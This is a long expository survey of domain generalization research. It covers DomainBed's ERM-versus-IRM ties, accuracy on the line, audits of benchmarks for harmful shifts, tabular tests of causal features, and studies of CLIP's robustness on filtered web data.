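The rule for picking a network matters because a real user has no labelled data from the new environment. Two of DomainBed's rules need no such data. The more successful of them takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments, and the other leaves out each training environment in turn. A third, the "oracle", looks at labelled images from the hidden environment, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. These are the average accuracies in the hidden environments, in percent, with held-back training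 images and with the oracle:

| | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

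Without the oracle, the best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%, and no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. Most of IRM's one-point deficit comes from DomainNet. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this is because they used a larger network, altered the training images more heavily (cropping, flipping and recolouring), tuned carefully and, for the rotated digits, had more data.

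The tie on Colored MNIST is different because each score averages three runs, and in two of them the training data include the environment with reversed colours. In those two runs, training does not push ERM to rely on colour. When the reversed-colour environment is held out for testing, ERM and DomainBed's other methods score at most 10.5%, according to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022). IRM's 70.2% with oracle selection implies that some of its networks relied much less on colour. The ordinary selection rule rejected them because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in the training environments. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) likewise found that on Colored MNIST, networks with higher validation accuracy do worse in the new environment.

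### Stronger baselines and pretrained networks

DomainBed later grew to 14 algorithms. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that most of the gains reported earlier came from inconsistent evaluation. Another suite, WILDS, appeared in 2021 with ten datasets from practical settings, such as satellite images and tissue slides from several hospitals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which no method consistently beat ERM on these suites.

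Scores have since risen sharply, because recent methods start from networks pretrained on web-scale data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether the methods themselves had improved or only their starting point. They divided DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image to the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method did poorly on the rest. This favours the coverage explanation, although having similar images in the pretraining data was not enough. Teterwak and colleagues found that results depended on how well the network had learned those images.

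Pretraining also makes the original DomainBed result harder to interpret. On every dataset except those of digits, ERM and the methods compared with it started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that such pretraining leaks information about test environments that resemble ImageNet. In DomainBed, ERM scored 97.8% on the photographs in PACS after training on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but 79.1% on the sketches after training on the other three styles. The leak probably accounts for part of that difference.

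### Accuracy on the line

A second finding seemed to explain the ties. Miller and co-authors reported in 2021 that among models trained on the same data, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, and that the relation is close to a straight line. They called this accuracy on the line. The line appears after a conversion of each accuracy by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 100%. The property holds if there are a number a and a small number ε such that, for every model f,

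|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

With a = 2 and ε = 0, for example, a model with 84.1% accuracy in distribution has 69.1% accuracy out of distribution, and one with 97.7% in distribution has 84.1% out of distribution. If a is negative, models that are more accurate in distribution are less accurate out of distribution.

Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. A network that gains accuracy from a spurious feature should lose accuracy where that feature no longer predicts the answer in the same way. If real data were like Colored MNIST, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy would often do worst in other environments. The line also suggested a simple way to choose a model for a new environment. Where the pattern holds, one can pick the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, as *Agreement-on-the-Line*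 (2022) explains.

Models can lose much of their accuracy on new data even when those that score higher on familiar data also score higher on new data. On Terra Incognita, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.89, yet ERM identified fewer than half of the animals there in DomainBed. The correlation is also not always positive. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on new data fell as accuracy on familiar data rose in several real datasets. They argued that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models compared.

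### Test sets without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, give a different reason for both the ties and the rising lines: most of the test sets lack the kind of change that causal methods guard against. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the non-causal feature's correlation with the label must reverse in the new environment or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A benchmark that does not meet the conditions is "misspecified" as a test of robustness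 to spurious features.

A made-up example shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a network classifies animals by two cues, body shape and background. The cues are equally informative in training, with independent noise, and either one alone gives 84% accuracy. ERM weights them equally and reaches 92%. Let s be the strength of the link between background and animal in the test environment, as a fraction of its strength in training. ERM's accuracy there is Φ((1 + s)/√2), while a rule that uses only shape stays at Φ(1):

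| Strength of the background link, s | ERM | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (fully reversed) | 50% | 84% |

Ignoring the background helps only when s is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When s is 0.7, the link between background and label has clearly changed, so the background counts as spurious, but a perfectly causal predictor still performs worse than ordinary training (ERM). Models that use the background more also tend to do better both in and out of distribution, which produces the pattern called "accuracy on the line."

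Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a harmful case from medicine in its account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in one dataset showed the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a network trained on them learned to detect the tube. It could miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test set from another hospital would not expose the problem if its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes.

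Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that all but a few still show accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified. In DomainBed, Colored MNIST is the clear case of a harmful shift, because the link between colour and label reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that in the other six datasets the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite test images in WILDS date from several years after the training images, but the training data's spurious correlations don't reverse. It adds that Waterbirds and CelebA, which do contain spurious correlations, have no unseen test environments.

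Stanford HAI reports that the team also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. How the comments are divided into environments seems to matter, because the version that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used has a correlation of 0.98 between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

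A defender of the coverage explanation can use the audit to argue that, if most datasets from real hospitals, cameras and websites contain no harmful reversal, such reversals may be rare and ERM is a sensible default. That is a fair argument about average performance, but it doesn't show that ERM learned stable features, and it offers little reassurance where one rare reversal could do serious harm. The defender can also object that selecting benchmarks without accuracy on the line favours those on which ERM does badly, so the selected benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often ERM fails in practice.

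Existing methods may not help even when a shift is harmful. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data. Methods designed for new environments beat ordinary training (ERM) significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did poorly compared with ERM on data without the added correlation.

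### Hidden subsets and OODSelect

A test set that looks harmless on average may still contain many images on which a spurious feature does damage. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such images with a procedure called OODSelect. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same training environments. They recorded each model's in-distribution accuracy and which test images it classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for S test images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their in-distribution accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the procedure gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

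corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

where acc_OOD(s) is the accuracy on the weighted images and the second term keeps the total weight close to S.

For each test set, the table lists the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation, full set | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
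|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

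Only the X-ray subset makes up more than half of its test set. The paper concludes that outliers do not explain the results. But for hospital 5 and PACS the rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few extreme models produced the negative figure.

With 71,433 X-rays to choose from, an optimizer could probably find a subset that produces a negative correlation for the models used in the search, even if their errors were random. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models for the search and 20% for tuning, and took their results from the remaining 20%. On the X-rays, the correlation also remained negative, though its strength changed, when the search and test models came from separate families of architecture.

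They also tried other ways of selecting images. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images mostly had correlations near zero, though some were clearly negative (−0.44 for the X-rays and −0.51 for hospital 5). Images that an image-text model placed farthest from the training images often gave positive correlations. Unfamiliar appearance therefore doesn't account for the inverse pattern, which is some evidence against a simple explanation based on data coverage.

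The results on held-out models show that better models do systematically worse on some images. They don't show how many, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effect. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, 700 of which all models classify correctly. The better models might be ten points more accurate on another 200 and ten points less accurate on the last 100. They would then be more accurate over the full set. Removing the 200 would leave 80% of the test set, on which the better models are less accurate overall, although only 100 images cause the difference. The 77% for chest X-rays may be inflated in the same way.

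The cause is also uncertain. Wrong labels can produce an inverse pattern without any spurious feature. In a two-answer task, a model that is truly right 90% of the time will agree with a wrong label about 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time will agree with it about 30% of the time. The comparison with the most misclassified images doesn't fully exclude this explanation, because it tends to select images that nearly every model gets wrong. The X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

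Evidence about what the selected images have in common is mixed. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to pick infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out centred bobcats in daylight, which resemble the training images. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images were labelled with a miscellaneous group of conditions of the lung lining (pleura), against 61% in the full set. The mix of sex and race also differed significantly. For the ordinary image collections, automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were unreliable.

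Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested image-text models that they had not trained on these datasets. The correlations on the selected images were strongly positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers caution against treating these correlations as evidence of robustness. Both sets of images may have been new to the models, or the models may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

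### What a tie would have to rule out

A tie between ERM and a causal method is informative only if the benchmark contains a feature that helps in training and hurts in testing. A designer can check this with a reference model that cannot use the feature, such as the greyscale network for coloured digits. If the reference model doesn't beat ERM in the new environment, a causal method gains nothing by discarding the feature. The feature's link to the label must also vary across enough training environments for the causal method to detect the variation. Test labels must not be used to choose the networks, and the pretraining data must not cover the test environment. Separate scores for different parts of the test set would help show whether an average hides a reversal.

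If both methods tied near the reference model's accuracy on such a benchmark, the result would support the coverage explanation, because ordinary training on the available variety would have been enough. A tie far below that accuracy would show only that both methods failed, as they did on the reversed colours. The six other DomainBed datasets have not passed even the first check, so ties on them support neither explanation. Those ties are still a good reason to start with ERM when the expected shift resembles those in DomainBed.

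When ordinary training (ERM) and causal methods both fail, the next step is to add variety to the training data and run ERM again. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) did this with Colored MNIST. Worst-case accuracy stayed far below the median when the added environment had colour agreeing with the label 70% of the time, but came much closer to it when they agreed 20% of the time. This is the expected result if the failure came from poor data coverage, since only the second addition makes colour less accurate than shape on the pooled training images. But *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports that, without any such addition, a causally motivated method scored about 50 points above the others on test images where the relationship between colour and label was reversed, which supports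 the causal explanation.

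## Sixteen tabular tasks with causal and non-causal features

Tabular data allows a more direct test of the causal explanation than photographs do. Each column has a name, such as age or blood pressure, so a researcher can decide which columns describe causes of the outcome and train a model on those alone. If models fail in new environments because they rely on non-causal correlations, this model should lose less accuracy there than one trained on all the columns.

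In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a 2023 collection of tabular datasets with natural shifts between environments. In one task, a model trained on data from other parts of the United States predicts whether an employed adult in New England earns at least $56,000. In another, a model trained on people with more education predicts unemployment among people without a high school diploma.

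### Sorting the columns

Nastl and Hardt consulted medical and social research to sort the columns. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, adds those that plausibly affect the target and those where causation may run both ways. Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target. In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the 25 columns divide like this:

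| Group | Columns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Body mass index, diet, exercise, alcohol, income |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but the strict causal set excludes it because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The strict set therefore omits some causes by design, so the wider set is the fairer test of the causal explanation.

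For each task and set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained models with 12 methods, or 23 when the task had enough training environments for methods that need several. They tried 50 settings of each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training environments, so tuning used no labels from the new environment. They then compared only the models that no other model with the same features beat on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They also included the best results from TableShift's own experiments. Those experiments presumably used all the features, so including them may have slightly favoured the full set. The main comparison involved about 42,000 models.

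### All the features did at least as well

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the training environments and the new one. When moved to the new environment, they lost significantly less accuracy than the strict causal models in seven tasks, and about as much as the arguably causal models in 15. The strict causal models lost less only on the hospital death task, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

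The differences vary widely in size across tasks. In the new environment, the accuracies plotted for diabetes all lie between about 82% and 84%, and those for unemployment between roughly 95% and 96%, even though both plots include a model that always guesses the same answer. For income they run from roughly 60% to 80%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish models well when one answer is much more common than the other, but the findings held when Nastl and Hardt gave both answers equal weight. A more serious limitation is that the strict causal models did little more than guess the more common answer in seven of the 16 tasks, so their results on those tasks can't show whether causal knowledge transfers.

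More exact figures come from Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a presentation of their work on hidden confounding that uses the same sorting. These are their overall accuracies, in percent, for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and for an ordinary neural network:

| | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, training environments | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
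| XGBoost, new environment | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, training environments | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Neural network, new environment | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

XGBoost gains 7.1 points in the new environment when it uses all the features instead of only the strictly causal ones, but 6.8 of those points come from the arguably causal features. The clearly non-causal features add only 0.3 points, and they lower the neural network's score by half a point. The results are therefore mainly evidence that leaving out plausible causes hurts performance. Still, including non-causes did little harm, which is a problem for the causal explanation because it predicts that these features will cause errors in a new environment.

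In the five tasks with anti-causal features, Nastl and Hardt found that models using only those features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Adding those features to the causal ones still improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Methods that look for causal structure automatically did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM and four related methods, and none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, the statistical test that IRM was developed from, selected features as causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run. An older algorithm did so in four of 14 tasks, but the causes it selected for unemployment included weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a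 result of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether a mistake in sorting the features could explain the findings by removing or adding single features and, in most tasks, testing 500 random sets of features. Almost none of these alternatives beat the full set. The exception was a task about predicting whether pupils answer an online exercise correctly, where accuracy in new schools rose when the model was not given the skill the exercise tested. The skill is clearly a cause of success, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. Poor coverage of a cause may therefore have reduced accuracy more here than reliance on a non-cause.

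### Worst-case optimality and mild shifts

These results don't contradict the mathematics behind causal prediction, which concerns the worst case. Suppose that the features include every direct cause of Y, and that the new environment differs from the old one only through interventions on the features. The causal predictor then solves

min over predictors f of [ max over interventions on X of the expected loss of f ]

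where the interventions can be arbitrarily large. In other words, no other predictor has a better guarantee against every possible intervention. But a predictor with a worse guarantee can have a much lower error under the shifts that actually occur.

The chain that Arjovsky and colleagues used to explain IRM, from X₁ to Y to X₂, also shows how large a shift has to be:

Y = X₁ + N₁,  X₂ = Y + N₂

where the noises N₁ and N₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor is X₁. Its error is N₁, so its mean squared error is 1, whatever happens to X₂. The best predictor from both features is (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is (N₁ − N₂)/2, which has a mean square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Now let the new environment add a constant d to X₂. The error becomes (N₁ − N₂ − d)/2, with a mean square of

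0.5 + d²/4

This exceeds 1 only when d² is greater than 2, so the causal predictor predicts better only if the shift is larger than about 1.41. A shift of that size is substantial, since it equals one standard deviation of the ordinary scatter of X₂ around X₁.

A predictor can also combine the two features. If it puts weight w on X₂ and 1 − w on X₁, its mean squared error is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²), which is lowest at w = 1/(2 + d²).

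| Shift d | Error of X₁ alone | Error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Best weight on X₂ | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1.00 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 1/11 | 0.91 |

If we know only that the shift is at most D, the safest weight on X₂ is 1/(2 + D²), which is small for a large D but never zero. Ignoring X₂ is optimal only if the shift has no limit. Anchor regression, which Reddy and colleagues describe, makes a similar compromise in linear models between using only the causal features and using all the features.

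Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in artificial data with causes, effects, other correlated features and confounders. They shifted one part of the system at a time by up to ten units. Using all the features gave the best accuracy unless the effects of the target shifted strongly, in which case the causal features did best.

They also suggest a simpler reason for their results. Under a pure covariate shift, where only the mix of people changes, the best possible predictor stays the same. Models such as XGBoost often come close to that predictor on tables with few columns, so ordinary training would carry over well. This coverage explanation requires no causal knowledge, but the training data must include every kind of person in reasonable numbers.

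### Causes that nobody recorded

The experiment may not have tested the worst-case guarantee, which applies only if the set of causes is complete. Experts can sort only the columns they have, and a survey may omit family history, local hospital policy or the strength of the economy, so even a perfect sorting could miss some causes. Nastl and Hardt partly agree, describing their sets as approximations of the true causes and concluding that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like theirs.

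Unrecorded causes can also explain why non-causal features help. In the example above, suppose that X₂ keeps its relation to Y but an unrecorded cause raises Y by s in the new environment. The causal predictor uses only X₁, which does not reflect this change, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + s². X₂ is an effect of Y and rises too, so the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises only from 0.5 to 0.5 + s²/4. With s = 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5. The model with the non-causal feature is more accurate, and its performance also drops less in the new environment, as in seven of the 16 tasks.

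Reddy and colleagues use this idea to explain more generally why models trained on all the features predict better than models trained on only the causal ones. Their real-world example is predicting which households receive food stamps, where each state's eligibility rules are a hidden influence on the answer. A column that neither causes the answer nor results from it can still be a proxy for such an influence, because it carries information about it. They prove that adding a proxy makes the features more informative within each environment and reduces concept shift, the change between environments in the answer's probability given the features. The mix of feature values then differs more between environments, but that does less harm if the model has learned the right answer for each combination.

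*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports a similar result for intensive-care patients. A network that used only the variables that an algorithm estimated to be direct causes of the outcome predicted well on out-of-distribution data. But a version fine-tuned on all the recorded variables did even better, and beat IRM and similar methods in most cases. The researchers say this may be because the other variables contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture.

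The objection is therefore a better defense of the theory than of the practice of discarding non-causal columns, because anyone who builds a predictor from such a table is missing the same causes. Even a complete list of causes might not be enough, because, as Nastl and Hardt point out, social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

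### A few labelled cases from the new environment

Causal knowledge may be more useful to someone who has a few labelled records from the new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is so for linear regression. The learner has many records from the old environment, n records from the new one, and a list of M candidate sets of features. Partial causal knowledge shortens the list. For instance, if the analyst knows the causal graph but not which variables have shifted, the list contains one or more sets for each possibility.

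The learner first trains one model per candidate set on the old records. It then uses half of the new records to discard candidates whose predictions are too far from those of a model trained only on the new environment, which keeps the old data from seriously hurting performance. It uses the other half to blend the remaining candidates and drop those too far from the blend, repeating both steps until no candidate is too far away.

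What matters is the margin Δ, the gap in error between the best candidate and the next best in the new environment. If the old records are plentiful and the best candidate is good, the procedure matches that candidate once Δ is larger than roughly

log(M) / n

so the number of new records needed grows like 1/Δ. Simply choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on the new records can require a number that grows like 1/Δ². For a margin of 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is the difference between a hundred records and ten thousand. There is also a minimum number of records that depends on the number of features, but not on how accurate the final model has to be.

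Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Even with only two candidates and unlimited old data, if n is below a constant divided by Δ, every algorithm has cases in which, with some fixed probability, its error is at least Δ/8 above the lowest achievable. Causal knowledge then can't reliably identify the better model. When Δ is small, though, the wrong candidate is only slightly worse.

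Their worked example extends the one above. Y has two causes and two effects, all the noises have variance 1, and in the new environment both causes and one of the effects shift by t. The errors are:

| Features used | Mean squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable effect | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The full model is the best of the three for shifts up to about 1.22. Beyond that, the model with the causes and the stable effect is best, though the full model still beats the model with only the causes up to about 2.45. At t = 3, the model with the causes and the stable effect beats the full model by 0.83, so very few new records are needed to tell them apart. At t = 1.3, the margin is only 0.02, and telling them apart takes about 40 times as many records. As in the earlier arithmetic, causal knowledge helps most under large shifts.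 The result also shows that a good causal method needs to discard only those effects of the target whose own mechanism has changed.

Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on two real datasets. One came from the Causal Chamber, an apparatus that includes a tunnel of lights and sensors that experimenters can intervene on. The learner trained on three environments and then received a few records from a new one with an intervention. The other dataset recorded the activity of ten genes in single cells. They report that the experiments support their theory, but the gene data provide little evidence about the value of causal knowledge. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of genes, so the list had to contain all 512 possible sets, just as it would for someone with no causal knowledge.

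### Causal structure as a guide

Some recent results are more favourable to causal methods. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used causal structure to guide feature engineering, the construction of new columns from existing ones, such as the ratio of two measurements. The system estimates a causal graph and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and the rest. It then learns by trial and error which columns to combine, with extra reward for improvements that use likely causes. It scored highest on 14 of 15 datasets. When the researchers replaced the causal groups with groups based on correlation, performance fell by 8% on a dataset of wine ratings and by 3% on one of house prices.

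Under artificial shifts, CAFE lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. The researchers designed these shifts to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favours a causal method. A more realistic test used census data of the kind behind several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the data changed from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three changes, a similar system without causal guidance did worse than using the original columns without feature engineering.

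This is good evidence that a search through thousands of possible columns can pick up unstable correlations, and that rough causal knowledge reduces the risk. But CAFE never has to discard the non-causal columns, so its success is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding. It also assumes linear relations and no hidden confounders when it estimates the graph, and Malarkkan and colleagues warn that severe confounding limits its use. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) comes closer to challenging Nastl and Hardt directly, because it does discard columns. It looks for sets of features whose error is low on average and varies little between environments, and it reports better out-of-distribution predictions than competing methods on real tables.

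Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address a case where the standard causal predictor fails because the mechanism behind the target changes. They use a variable that the target affects through a stable mechanism. Suppose that, among people with the same value of X₁, a measurement averages 0 in those without a disease and 10 in those with it, in every environment. If it averages 4 among such people in a new environment, 40% of them must have the disease. We can calculate this without any diagnoses from the new environment. On data from the light tunnel, the method consistently beat both standard training and other methods based on invariance. The experimenters had intervened on the apparatus, so the data, unlike most survey data, contained the kind of change that causal theory describes.

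Nastl and Hardt themselves name a medical task for which causal modelling may be necessary. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. In these records, patients with a history of asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would be accurate in any hospital with the same policy. But doctors who followed its predictions would send home patients whose low risk depended on intensive care.

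## Image-text models retrained on filtered data

The DomainBed results are hard to interpret because the networks were pretrained on web images, which may have included the styles used in the tests. Several groups have since filtered web data and retrained a network from scratch on what remained. Most of this work concerns CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million web images and their accompanying texts in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

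### CLIP and effective robustness

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, so that a program can calculate how similar the two are. Each training step takes N image-text pairs (32,768 in the original) and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i to every text j. Training lowers the loss

−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(τsᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(τsᵢⱼ) ) + log( e^(τsᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(τsⱼᵢ) ) ]

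The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for text i. The number τ, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

A user can then classify pictures without training CLIP further. The user writes a text for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a lion", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million examples.

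CLIP's behaviour on unusual pictures attracted more attention. According to Fang and colleagues, most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP loses about 6. Years of work on new training algorithms had produced no such gain. CLIP also lost much less than earlier networks on drawings (ImageNet-Sketch) and on art and other renditions (ImageNet-R). Since CLIP had not trained on ImageNet, it seemed unlikely to have learned that dataset's peculiarities.

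A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy on the line, the tendency of models with higher in-distribution accuracy to do better on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

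Here β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. If ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the shifted test, a new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 85% on ImageNet and lies exactly on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, even if it gets more of the shifted images right than the first model.

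Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred wordings of CLIP's texts, and some raised its effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect. The 2020 paper therefore also measures whether a change raises accuracy on the shifted data.

### Ruling out the captions and the loss function

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 labelled ImageNet photographs back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained CLIP on the photographs with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with their labels. The two kinds of model had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective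 robustness.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP more robust. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions and fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Contrastive losses didn't explain the robustness either, since networks trained with them on ImageNet gained little or no robustness.

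Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation, which left the training distribution. That term covers everything about the images, so it leaves at least two possibilities. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the web collection might contain a lot of drawings. CLIP would have generalized to a new style only in the first case.

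### Removing test-like images, then a whole style

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for images similar to those in test sets. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP did better on sketches that resembled LAION images, recognizing up to 69% of those with copies there and 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

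For each test image, they then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. The remaining collection resembled the test images no more closely than ImageNet did. Pruning for six test sets at once removed about 12 million of the 200 million images. When they retrained CLIP on collections pruned this way, its accuracy fell only slightly.

The pruning had removed individual pictures but left others in the same styles, so this result was weaker evidence of generalization than it seemed. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection, more than 11 million images, were still renditions.

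To remove the style itself, they labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images had fine textures, and renditions had flat or simplified ones. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them so strictly that 98% of the images accepted in a validation test were correctly classified, so the filter for natural images missed 59% of the natural images in that test. It still yielded LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and a second filter yielded LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets.

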